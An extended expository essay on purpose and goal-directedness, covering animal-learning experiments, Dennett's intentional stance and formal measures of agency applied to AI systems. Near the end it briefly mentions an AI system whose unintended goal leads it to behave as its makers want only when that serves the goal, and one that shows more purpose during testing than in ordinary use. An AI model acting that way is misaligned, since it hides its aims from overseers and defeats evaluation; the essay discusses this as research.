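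Suppose a new pesticide made every egg in the world infertile last night. Hens will still sit on their eggs this morning, so Millikan seems right that they sit because of what sitting did in the past. But a farmer who has heard about the pesticide will switch off her incubator, because her behaviour depends on what she now believes incubating will do, whatever it did before.

### Selection by survival and selection by reward

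Outside human action, Wright's definition applies most clearly to natural selection. Garson quotes the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who wrote in 1906 that purpose in a reflex is "no longer considered evidence that a psychical process attaches to it". Sherrington reasoned that, on Darwin's theory, every reflex must have a purpose. The headless frog can therefore wipe its thigh in order to remove the acid whether or not its spinal cord is conscious, which Pflüger and Lotze could both have accepted.

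Millikan's version also helps explain why the torpedo whose steering someone has wired backwards still has the goal of hitting ships. It doesn't tend to hit them, but it has steering of this design because the design has guided other torpedoes to ships. If the torpedo is the first of its kind, only the designer's intention can give it that goal.

Learning from reward works in a similar way within one lifetime. A rat in a box sniffs, scratches, rears up and happens to press a lever. A food pellet drops, and over the next hour the rat presses more and scratches less. It presses because pressing has brought food. In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), the psychologist B. F. Skinner treated this as the same kind of causation as natural selection, one found only in living things and in machines that living things make. He wrote that selection had replaced the concept of purpose, in a line reproduced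 in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* (2020).

Wright would say that selection explains how the rat can have a purpose, whereas Skinner would say that it shows we don't need the word "purpose". *Adaptation, Teleology, and Selection by Consequences* takes a position closer to Skinner's. It argues that selection processes are neither mechanistic nor teleological, and that only mentalistic and vitalistic processes are teleological. Much of this disagreement is about the word "teleological", since all the parties can agree that the rat presses because earlier presses brought food. They could still disagree about whether the rat also *knows* that pressing brings food, which experiments can help to settle.

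### The leaking hose

In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse described a laboratory hose that springs a leak. The escaping gas knocks out any scientist who comes to seal the leak, so the leak persists. Under Wright's parallel definition of a *function*, a thing's function is something it does that both explains why the thing is there and results from its being there. Knocking out scientists meets both conditions, but nobody thinks it is the leak's function.

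Boorse's other example is obesity, which can make a person less active and so help to maintain itself. Koons adds the example of ice that lies in a crack in a rock and holds the crack open. Behaviour can follow the same pattern. A woman lies awake worrying that she can't sleep. The worry keeps her awake, and she goes on worrying because she is awake, but she isn't worrying in order to stay awake.

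According to Garson, philosophers most often reply that an effect is a thing's function only if the thing was selected over alternatives because of that effect. The leak didn't displace other leaks that were worse at knocking people out, but the hen's sitting did displace other behaviour, and so did the rat's pressing, at least if we count reward as a form of selection.

A weaker version of the reply drops the requirement of competition. It counts only inherited traits whose effects helped their bearers to reproduce. This excludes the hose, which has no offspring. But it also excludes the rat's lever pressing, which is learned rather than inherited, so it is too narrow to cover learned behaviour.

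Andrew Woodfield replied that a function must also benefit its owner. Koons supports this with an example from Alvin Plantinga. A cruel regime introduces a gene that damages the sight of a minority, and then eliminates every member who lacks it. The gene survives by selection because it damages sight, but damaging sight is hardly its function. Benefit seems a good requirement for the parts of organisms but a poor one for acts, since a man who ruins himself to take revenge on his brother still has revenge as his end.

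Explanations based on past selection work poorly for anything new. Koons points out that on Millikan's account a new adaptation has no function when it first appears, because it hasn't yet helped anything to reproduce. This is odd but tolerable in biology, and a much more serious problem for human action. Suppose an inventor straps on home-made wings and jumps off a barn. No one has ever flown by flapping such wings, so past success can't explain the jump. Flapping them doesn't tend to produce flight either, so his action doesn't meet even Wright's first condition. Yet he jumped in order to fly, because he believed the wings would work.

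Some philosophers have tried to treat invention as selection too. In Garson's account of this proposal, a designer imagines variations and carries out only the most suitable, so the selection takes place in her mind. This may well describe how people design things, but a designer who rejects a wing because it would snap is acting on a predicted failure, whereas natural selection depends on actual failures. So the proposal explains her choice by something very like Dewey's end-in-view rather than by the past consequences of similar acts.

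Wright's definition therefore covers two different sorts of behaviour. For a criterion of mind, we want to tell them apart, and psychologists have a method for doing this with rats.

### Spoiling the food

The method depends on a narrower sense of "goal-directed" than Wright's. In this sense, an action is *goal-directed* if it depends on the agent's knowledge of what the action causes and on how much the agent values that result now. A *habit* is a response that a situation triggers because the response was rewarded there before. A rat that presses a lever out of habit still presses it for food by Wright's definition, although a psychologist would deny that its pressing is goal-directed.

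In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment that separates the two:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. The experimenters then gave some of them pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After several pairings, these rats ate far fewer pellets. Other rats had both the pellets and the illness, but at separate times.
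3. The rats went back to the lever, which no longer produced anything.

The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less.

No pellets came in the test. If they had, a rat might have pressed, tasted something nasty and pressed less the next time, which needs no foresight. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked. Each had learned that pressing brings pellets, and later that these pellets are bad, and had to combine the two to press less in the test. If pressing were purely a habit, disliking the pellets would not make the first press of the test any less likely.

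The effect is fairly easy to obtain after modest training. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports a lithium chloride test on four groups of rats, three of which had received drugs that block dopamine receptors during training. Across the groups, rats with an aversion to the food pressed markedly less (*F*(1, 56) = 24.3, *p* < 0.001), and the size of the effect didn't differ detectably between groups.

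Letting animals fill up on a food is a gentler way to change its value than making them ill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed for a liquid food of one flavour. They then had 45 minutes to fill up on that flavour before one test, and on a different flavour before another. They drank about the same amount each time, so they were equally full. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned.

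Experimenters tested whether the box simply reminds a rat of food it now dislikes and so puts it off doing anything at all. They gave thirsty rats several responses whose results differed only in a minor flavour, then made one flavour unpleasant. In a test without rewards, the rats cut down mainly on the responses that had produced that flavour, whereas general disgust with the box would have reduced all of them.

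These experiments are good evidence that rats have some knowledge of what their actions bring about, but that knowledge is limited. Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then tested them when they weren't hungry. They pressed less only if they had previously eaten those pellets while full. So a rat seems to need to eat food on a full stomach to learn that it is worth less to it then. A person could probably infer this without the experience.

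### How an action becomes a habit

Adams later found that the effect depends on how much training the rats have had. Those that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once the food was spoilt, but those that had earned 500 went on pressing as before. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a long series of experiments that replicated the finding. The overtrained rats refuse the pellets when offered them but keep pressing the lever that used to supply them. Someone who drives towards her old office on the first day of a new job makes the same sort of mistake.

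Dickinson proposed that a habit forms when an animal stops experiencing a correlation between how much it responds and how much reward it gets, rather than through repetition itself. A new rat presses a lever in bursts, so it sees that it gets pellets when it presses and none when it doesn't. With practice it presses steadily, and no longer sees what happens when it stops.

The rule for delivering food also affects this correlation. On a ratio rule, where each press has a one-in-three chance of earning a pellet, a rat gets about 3 pellets a minute from 10 presses and about 7 from 20. On an interval rule, where a pellet becomes available about once a minute and waits for the next press, the rat gets about one pellet a minute at either rate. If Dickinson is right, rats on an interval rule should form habits sooner. Limited training with a low correlation between pressing and reward also favoured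 habits, which fits his idea.

In a study by Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), preschool children behaved as his explanation predicts. They earned video clips by performing actions. One group chose between two actions throughout training, and the other had only one action available at a time. The experimenters then showed the children one of the clips until they tired of it. Afterwards, the children who had chosen between actions preferred the one that led to the other clip, while the rest did both about equally. Both groups had performed each action equally often in training, so repetition alone can't explain the difference.

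But overtraining doesn't always produce a habit, even in rats, and two experiments with alcohol had different results. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, after extended training for sugar solution, with or without alcohol, lithium chloride made no significant difference to the rats' pressing in any of three groups (*p* = 0.35, 0.85 and 0.66). In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had just drunk their fill of alcohol pressed much less for it, both after 50 sessions and after at least 100 (*F*(1, 43) = 132.3, *p* < 0.001).

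The rats that stayed goal-directed were on a ratio rule, which fits Dickinson's explanation. But one group in the other study was on a ratio rule too, and it showed no effect. The methods also differed, since one study made the drink sickening and the other let the animals have their fill. A non-significant difference is also weak evidence of no difference.

It has been even harder to show that longer training produces habits in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press buttons for snacks and then let them eat one snack until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing. Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits by longer training. Four laboratories, led by Eva Pool (2022), ran a joint experiment with a plan published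 in advance and found no overall effect of the amount of training. In an unplanned analysis, longer training seemed to make people more habitual if they were low in stress, whereas people high in stress were habitual from the start.

People may still have habits. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had people practise pressing particular keys for particular symbols over several days, then swapped some of the keys. People pressed the new keys correctly when they had time to think, but often pressed the old ones when they had to respond within about half a second. They still had the practised response, but could usually stop it if they had time. Experiments that give participants plenty of time to decide whether they want another crisp may therefore be poor tests of habit.

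### A stored value and a computed one

Researchers often describe the difference in terms from the mathematics of learning. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (Perez, 2019) notes that theorists generally assume several systems control behaviour, including a goal-directed one. Suppose pressing the lever yields food with probability 0.9, and the food is worth 10 to the rat.

One way to value the press is to keep a single number, *V*, and adjust it after each press. If *r* is the worth of what the rat got, the new value is:

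*V* + 0.1(*r* − *V*)

The 0.1 is a learning rate, and a larger one would make *V* change faster. Over many presses, *V* will settle around the average reward of 9. The rat doesn't need to remember what the reward was.

Another way is to store two facts, the probability that pressing yields food and the current value of food, and multiply them when choosing. This also gives 0.9 × 10 = 9. As long as nothing changes, the two methods lead to the same behaviour.

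Now the food spoils, so that it is worth 0, and the rat finds this out away from the lever.

| | Stored value | Computed value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the food spoils | 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| After it spoils, before any press | 9 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
| After 1 more press | 8.1 | 0 |
| After 6 more presses | 4.8 | 0 |
| After 21 more presses | 1.0 | 0 |

If a second lever is worth 5, a rat that computes the levers' values will switch to it at once, while a rat that relies on the stored value will press the first lever six more times before switching.

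Choice is *model-free* when it relies on stored values of this kind, and *model-based* when it works out values from a model of what each action leads to. The model here has just one line. Experimenters need the comparison group in the test without food because even a model-free rat will slow down there, since it is getting nothing. But it will slow down just as quickly whether or not its food was spoilt. Only a rat that uses a model should begin at a lower rate when its food was spoilt.

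A stored value is still a prediction in the sense relevant here. It represents how much good will come of pressing the lever, and it is wrong once the food spoils. But it doesn't specify what the good will be, so a rat that has only stored values can expect a good outcome but can't foresee food.

Passing Adams and Dickinson's test also doesn't show that an animal thinks ahead step by step. In 1993 the neuroscientist Peter Dayan described a learner that stores, for each situation, how often it can expect to reach each later one. Suppose pressing a lever opens a cupboard that contains food. This learner has stored "pressing leads to food" as a single fact, so it will stop pressing when the food spoils. But if someone shows it that the food is now in a different cupboard, it will keep pressing until it has relearned the whole sequence. A learner that stored the two steps separately and combined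 them when choosing would stop at once. Both learners would stop if the food spoiled, so the test doesn't distinguish between them.

### Jays, ravens and tomorrow's breakfast

Planning for tomorrow seems to require more than pressing a lever for food in the next few seconds. Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) studied such planning in western scrub-jays, birds of the crow family that hide food and come back for it. Each bird woke on alternate mornings in one of two rooms, one where it always got breakfast and one where it never did. In the evenings, the birds ate powdered pine nuts, which they couldn't hide. Then one evening, without warning, they were given whole nuts, which they could store in either room. They stored about three times as many in the room without breakfast.

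In a second experiment, both rooms offered breakfast, peanuts in one and dog biscuits in the other. When the jays could store both foods, they tended to put each one in the room that didn't usually offer it.

The design's main strength is that it tested the birds the first time they stored food in these rooms, so they couldn't have learned from earlier results that one room was the better place. But a jay might have an inherited tendency to store food wherever it has been hungry, as a hen has a tendency to sit on eggs. That would explain the first experiment, and a second inherited tendency, to spread each kind of food around, would explain the other. Planning for the next morning would explain both results at once, but that isn't a very good reason to reject two separate tendencies in a bird whose ancestors lived by hiding food.

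Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) avoided this difficulty by testing ravens on tasks that ravens don't perform in the wild. Five birds learned to drop a stone into a box to release food. They later saw the box when they had no stone, and the experimenters then took the box away. An hour later the birds could take one object from a tray that held the stone and some useless objects, and the box came back 15 minutes after that. They chose the stone in nearly 80% of trials. They did about as well with a token that they could exchange for food, and they succeeded in nearly 90% of trials when the box was due back after 17 hours. They also usually preferred the stone to a smaller piece of food available immediately.

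Johan Lind (2018) argued that none of this requires planning. In his model an object that regularly leads to food acquires a value of its own. If *w* is the learned value of having a stone, *u* is the worth of whatever follows and *w*′ is the learned value of whatever follows, then the new value of having a stone is:

*w* + *a*(*u* + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *a* is the learning rate. During training the stone was repeatedly followed by food. If that food is worth 10, *w* rises towards 10, while the value of an object that never led to anything stays at 0. A raven that takes whichever object has the highest value will then choose the stone, even over a piece of food worth 3. The 17 hours make no difference, because the choice doesn't depend on when the box is coming back. Lind's simulated animals reproduced the main results of the raven studies and of similar studies with apes.

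A person who picks up a coin in the street with no purchase in mind behaves like the raven in Lind's model. The same account seems entirely plausible for the real ravens, since they had used the stone successfully many times before the test. The model doesn't rule out planning, but it shows that we can't infer from the ravens' success whether they planned, which is a serious problem for an experiment designed to find out.

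A test adapted from the work on rats would help show whether a raven plans or chooses the stone by its stored value. The experimenters could let the raven see that the box was broken, or spoil the food inside it. A bird that chose by stored value would still take the stone, while one that planned would leave it.

Markus Boeckle and colleagues (2020) came closer to such a test with New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild. The crows saw a baited apparatus, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. Different apparatuses needed different tools, and the five objects included tools that had been useful before and a low-quality piece of food. The crows chose the right tool for the apparatus they had just seen.

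A general liking for useful tools can't explain this. A more specific association might, because the memory of one apparatus could raise the value of the tool that had worked with it. But that explanation already includes much of what opponents of associative theories claim, since the crow would be choosing a tool because it remembers a particular apparatus and associates it with that tool's success. The remaining dispute is whether the crow represents the apparatus as something it is *going to* meet. Few birds took part, and other laboratories would need to repeat the result before anyone relied on it heavily.

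### Activity that runs ahead of the rat

Behaviour alone often can't show whether an animal is acting on past consequences or foreseen ones, so it helps to check whether anything inside the animal represents an outcome before it acts. Researchers can sometimes do this in rats. Many cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, are each most active when the rat is in a particular place. By recording from enough of these *place cells*, researchers can work out where the rat is without looking at it.

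Adam Johnson and David Redish (2007) recorded place cells while rats ran through a maze. Rats often stop at a junction and look one way and then the other, and the American psychologist Edward Tolman had long before suspected that they were mentally trying out the alternatives. While the rats paused, the cells' activity briefly matched places ahead of them, first down one arm and then down the other. This looks much like Dewey's description of a creature hesitating between two tendencies to act.

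Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster (2013) tested rats in an open arena where one well, in a new location each day, reliably held a drink. Just before a rat set off for the well, sequences of neural activity lasting a fraction of a second often traced a path from its current position to its destination. This happened even when the rat hadn't run from that starting point to that destination before, so the sequences weren't simply replays of earlier journeys.

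The rats may not use this activity to choose. The weather computer predicted frost without acting on the prediction, and hippocampal sequences could likewise have no effect on what the rat does. Anna Gillespie and colleagues (2021) found evidence of this in a maze with eight arms. A related kind of sequence, which occurs when rats are still, didn't predict which arm they would choose next. It more often represented places where they had found food in the past. Sequences that run forwards in space may sometimes be memories, or a way of maintaining them.

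Interfering with the hippocampus gives more direct evidence. Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody (2017) trained rats on a two-step task. The rat first chose left or right. Each choice usually led to its own reward port but occasionally to the other one, and the better port changed from time to time. If a rat goes left, ends up at the port that usually follows going right, and finds a reward there, a model-free rat will go left again, because going left was just rewarded. A rat that knows how the task works will go right, because that usually leads to the port where it found the reward. The rats mostly chose in the second way. They did so less when the experimenters temporarily silenced part of the hippocampus, though they could still perform the task.

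Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Dayan had already warned in 2015 that a well-practised animal might perform tasks like this one without planning. After thousands of trials, it could have learned a rule such as "after a reward at the right-hand port, go right", which produces the same choices as planning. So the experiment is stronger evidence that the hippocampus helps rats use the structure of the task than that rats look ahead each time.

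In a later experiment, Chongxi Lai and colleagues (2023) avoided part of this problem by connecting rats' hippocampal activity to a virtual-reality display. When the activity matched a location elsewhere in the virtual arena, the display moved the rat there, so it could reach a goal without walking. In another version, the rat stayed where it was and moved an object to a goal in the same way, and rats held the object near the goal for many seconds. Because the reward depended on the activity itself, the activity wasn't just a by-product of movement. The rats may have learned to produce it for the reward, much as they would learn to press a lever. Even so, they could represent a place they weren't in and sustain that representation while it was useful, and planning a route would require this ability.

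## Whether a system has ends or is only described as having them

People who play against a chess program soon start saying that it wants to get its queen out early or is worried about a rook. Describing it this way helps them predict its next move, which few of them could do from the program's code and nobody could do in time from the voltages in the computer's circuits. If pressed, they might add that the program doesn't *really* want anything. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) thought this denial meant much less than it seems to.

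### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do:

- From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's material. This works for anything in principle but is usually far too laborious.
- From the *design stance*, we assume the thing will do what it was built to do. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven, even if she has no idea what is inside.
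- From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as having beliefs and desires, and expect it to do whatever would be rational given those. A chess player assumes that the program knows the position and wants to win, and then looks for its best move.

Dennett held that if the intentional stance predicts something's behaviour reliably and in detail, that thing has beliefs and desires, and there is no further question of whether it really has them. On this view, the walker has the end of reaching the foot of the hill because assuming this lets us predict that she will go round a fallen tree. If we treat the stone as wanting to get there, we will wrongly expect it to go round the tree too. We could correct the prediction by attributing peculiar beliefs about trees to the stone, but we would be choosing those beliefs to fit the physics.

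### Are the patterns really there?

The usefulness of a method of prediction depends partly on who is using it. Robert Nozick suggested to Dennett that beings far cleverer than us might predict everything people do from physics alone. They would have no use for the intentional stance, which might seem to imply that, for them, we have no beliefs or desires.

Dennett replied with a story in which a Martian of this sort and an ordinary person compete at making predictions. They hear a woman say on the telephone that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and should buy some wine on the way. The person predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by tracking an enormous number of particles, and can't understand how the person did it. If the husband had taken another road or gone to another shop,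 the particles would have moved quite differently but the wine would still have arrived, and a Martian who knew only the physics would miss this.

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett says that a pattern is real, whether or not anyone has noticed it, if it allows a description of the data shorter than a complete list. Suppose a hundred binary digits alternate between 0 and 1, except that ten of them are wrong. Identifying the ten exceptions takes about 44 binary digits, so the rule and its exceptions together are much shorter than the original hundred.

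This is a good answer to the charge that observers invent the ends they see. But Dennett also accepted that two people could find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no fact that settles which is right. One friend may say that a man goes to church to please his mother, while another says he goes for the music. They could learn more by seeing whether he still went after his mother moved away, but Dennett thought some such disagreements might survive every possible test.

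Some critics think even a limited role for the observer is too much. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, discuss a related proposal, that agency depends on the observer's frame of reference. They object that agency would then belong to a perspective and not to the system itself. This worry is more serious for a criterion of mind, because whether the headless frog feels the acid surely can't depend on how an onlooker finds it convenient to describe the frog.

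### Comparing two kinds of description

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. It has four steps:

1. Write down a family of *device* descriptions. Each specifies how the thing responds to its inputs and its recent past, without mentioning a goal.
2. Write down a family of *agent* descriptions. Each names a goal and says that the thing usually takes one of the best steps towards it, with some rate of error.
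3. Work out how probable the observed behaviour is under each family, averaging over its members. Call these probabilities *M*(device) and *M*(agent).
4. Treat the two families as equally likely at the start. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the thing is an agent is then *M*(agent)/(*M*(agent) + *M*(device)).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to what was in the square ahead and to its own last move, which still allowed about 280 trillion rules. An agent could have any one of the balloons as its goal. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

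| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds in its favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 100 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy journey is better evidence of a goal than the direct one, because it was long and the balloon was hard to reach by accident. The result for random movement is less informative than it looks, because "device" was only the better of two poor descriptions. A model that gave each of the four possible moves an equal chance would predict the random movement about twenty times as well as the device family did.

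The result also depends on which agents the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. The device description was much more probable if agents could have only one goal throughout, but the agent description was more probable by an even larger margin once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally. They accept this sort of dependence and call the probability subjective.

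They also discuss AlphaGo, a Go-playing program containing a network that can choose a strong move from the board position without searching through later moves. A mechanical description of the network would include a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. The intentional stance therefore suits the network, even though the network doesn't look ahead while playing. So a high score on this test may be good evidence of an end without being evidence that anything foresees it.

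### Changing what an action does

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything designed to do so. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau and colleagues' method might classify such a rock as an agent, because the method is based only on what a thing actually does. They propose that agents are systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. By this definition the rock is not an agent, because it would not grow to fit a wider pipe.

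They illustrate this with a mouse on ice. The mouse stands between two squares and can head left or right, but one time in four it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it heads left, the probability is 0.3.

Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slides the opposite way three times in four. The probability of reaching the cheese is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3 if the mouse heads right, and 0.7 if it heads left. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the ice will head left, away from where the cheese usually is, while one with a fixed habit of turning right will still head right. James put obstacles in the way, but here the experimenter changes the effect of the same movement.

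A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues point out that the designers would have built the thermostat differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* counts as an agent. They say the same about software that learned by trial and error and then had its rules frozen.

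This seems right about where the thermostat's purpose comes from, but it makes the definition very broad. If sitting on eggs began to kill chicks, hens would eventually evolve to stop sitting. Natural selection and the hens together would seem to meet the definition, although neither foresees anything.

The mouse also has to be aware of the change, and Kenton and colleagues let it learn this through repeated trials. But a mouse that relied only on stored values would pass the test after enough bad outcomes. To test for foresight, an experimenter would have to let the mouse learn about the ice separately and then watch its first choice, as in the experiments with spoilt food. With a person or a language model, the experimenter could say that the ice had changed.

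### How much a goal helps to predict a choice

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Their measure is how much better we can predict a choice if we assume it serves a certain goal than if we assume it is random.

A *utility function U* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. Suppose an animal observes *s* and chooses *d* from *n* options. For each level of success the animal might have, MacDermott and colleagues take the rule that achieves that level while otherwise being as random as possible. For a single choice, this rule gives option *d* the probability:

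*p*(*d* | *s*) = exp(*β* × expected *U* of *d*, given *s*) / (the sum of the same expression over all *n* options)

The number *β* measures how strongly the goal governs the choice. If *β* is zero, all options are equally likely. As it increases, the best option becomes more and more likely. The score is then:

the highest value, over all *β*, of the average of log *p*(*d* | *s*), minus log(1/*n*)

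The average is over what the animal actually does, and the logarithms are natural. If the animal makes several choices, the terms for all of them are added before the best rule is chosen.

Suppose an animal can go left or right, and the cheese is always on the right. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and getting no cheese is worth −1.

- If the animal always goes right, a rule with a very large *β* predicts every choice with probability close to 1. The score is log 1 − log ½ = log 2, or about 0.69.
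- If it goes right 80 per cent of the time, the best rule does too, which requires *β* = log 2. The average logarithm is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. Subtracting log ½ gives about 0.19.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal over pure chance. In the first case, each choice is twice as likely given the goal as given a coin toss, so ten choices favour the goal by 1,024 to 1. In the second, ten choices typically favour it by only about 7 to 1.

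But the first animal may have no interest in cheese and always turn right. To find out, the experimenter can toss a coin to decide where the cheese goes. An animal that always turns right will then reach it half the time. If a rule sends the animal towards the cheese with probability *p*, the average logarithm is ½ log *p* + ½ log(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is ½, which gives a score of 0.

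| | Cheese always on the right | Cheese left or right at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always turns right | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |

While the cheese stays on the right, observation can't distinguish the animal in the first row from the one in the second. The score compares a goal only with chance, not with habit. Orseau and colleagues' method includes habits among its devices, but if both descriptions predict the same choices, it too has to rely on which seems simpler. Moving the cheese makes the two explanations predict different choices.

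The experimenter also has to move the cheese separately from anything else that might attract the animal. If a lamp always hangs above the cheese, an animal attracted to light will score 0.69 for cheese wherever the cheese goes. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure applies only to the conditions under which the data were collected, and that a goal that predicts behaviour well under those conditions may not predict it well under others.

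The cheese-avoider gets the top score because the measure is based on whether an animal's success or failure could be an accident, and always missing the cheese is no more accidental than always finding it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such animals a negative score instead.

If nobody knows the goal, one can try many utility functions and keep the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world with a cliff, where they made the rewarded area progressively larger. As the task became easier, the score for the real goal fell, because success was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to achieve it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so it looked as if it wanted only those.

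This method must restrict what counts as a goal. The animal that always turns right scores 0 for the goal of cheese but 0.69 for the goal of turning right. If a thing's own actions can be its goals, anything that behaves completely regularly gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore leave the choice of variables to the investigator. They say, for example, that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us very little.

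The measure doesn't reliably separate ends from means either. Suppose a dog's movements affect whether it gets dinner only by determining whether it is in the kitchen. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the means scores at least as high as the end, so the dog's score for being in the kitchen will be at least as high as its score for eating.

### The objection that nobody can measure this objectively

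Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that these difficulties can't be overcome, and that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Their central argument is that tests can't settle exactly what a system's goal is. When a mouse goes to some cheese, its goal may be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can replace the cheese with mozzarella and see whether the mouse still goes to it, but there will always be a finer distinction that she hasn't tested.

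They also imagine removing the cheese. Every movement is then equally useless for getting it, so a mouse searching for cheese scores 0, the same as one wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues can fairly reply that a low score means only that there is no evidence of a goal in the chosen variables. But the man looking for the Holy Grail would score 0 on the goal of finding it, however hard he looked.

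Two further arguments are weaker. One adds a second mouse. Each mouse's best move then depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. But a quantity can have a definite value even when it is too hard to calculate, such as the number of leaves on a large tree. For the other argument, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to identify a network's task from its internal numbers. The program did no better than guessing. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because many different internal arrangements can do the same job. They admit that the program may have been at fault, and anyone could have told the two groups apart by running the networks on both tasks.

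Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a way of modelling fits a system, and that several interpretations can be equally good. They accept the measures as useful tools, provided people state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. A defender of the measures could settle for that, but I think she can claim more.

A train's speed depends on what we measure it against, but once we have chosen a reference point, the speed isn't a matter of opinion. Similarly, once we have specified the cheese, its possible positions and the comparison with chance, anyone who does the sum will find that the animal that always turns right scores 0. Its score of 0.69 for turning right doesn't conflict with this, and the two scores together describe the animal better than either does alone. Kenton and colleagues' test supports the same reply, because whether the mouse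 heads the other way when the ice changes doesn't depend on how anyone prefers to describe it.

This reply leaves some indeterminacy. If two goals would lead to the same behaviour in all possible conditions, we can't tell from behaviour which one the mouse has, and perhaps there is no answer. But there may still be an answer to the coarser question of whether the mouse is following the cheese or just turning right. The reply also wouldn't satisfy James, who thought that nothing is an end until a conscious being wants it. A score can be objective without showing whether the mouse consciously wants anything.

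### Scoring purpose and foresight separately

Each of the measures so far gives a single answer to how goal-directed something is. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a test that scores AI systems separately, from 0 to 4, on purpose, foresight, acting on their own initiative, persistence over time and coherence. They want to know when a system needs closer supervision, and say explicitly that they are not testing for consciousness. Lassiter and Bent (2026) give the wording for each level in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of such tests. This table paraphrases three of the five levels for purpose and foresight.

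| Score | Purpose | Foresight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Has no goal and only reacts | Anticipates nothing |
| 2 | Keeps to a goal over a short period or within one setting | Identifies the direct results of its actions |
| 4 | Keeps to its goals in many settings | Reliably works out what would follow from several alternatives |

This separation is useful because purpose and foresight can come apart, as they do in the homing torpedo and the weather computer.

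Chiappetta and Mahari then average the five scores, which hides the difference again. Suppose one system scores 4 for purpose and 0 for foresight, another scores 0 for purpose and 4 for foresight, and both score 2 on the other three dimensions. Both average 2 and fall into the same band. Their practical advice makes better use of the separate scores. For example, if a system is persistent and takes the initiative but has little foresight, they suggest limiting how long it can run or which tools it can start using on its own.

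According to Lassiter and Bent, the foresight scale is also meant to measure whether a system predicts consequences and uses them in later decisions, but its levels mention only prediction, so the weather computer might score well without ever acting on a forecast. Chiappetta and Mahari present the test as a proposal, not a validated benchmark. They haven't yet shown that different people would give the same scores, and they warn that a system might display more purpose or foresight during a test than it has in ordinary use.

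### Looking for the goal inside

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give two reasons to examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour. A system that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it. A system with a goal its makers did not intend may still behave as they want when this serves its own goal.

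Researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, on navigating grids with walls. The model was given the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. On 300 grids, with ten attempts at each, it made more mistakes as the grids became larger and more crowded. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the finish, made no detectable difference. This is some evidence that the model was responding to the task and not to a familiar arrangement of symbols.

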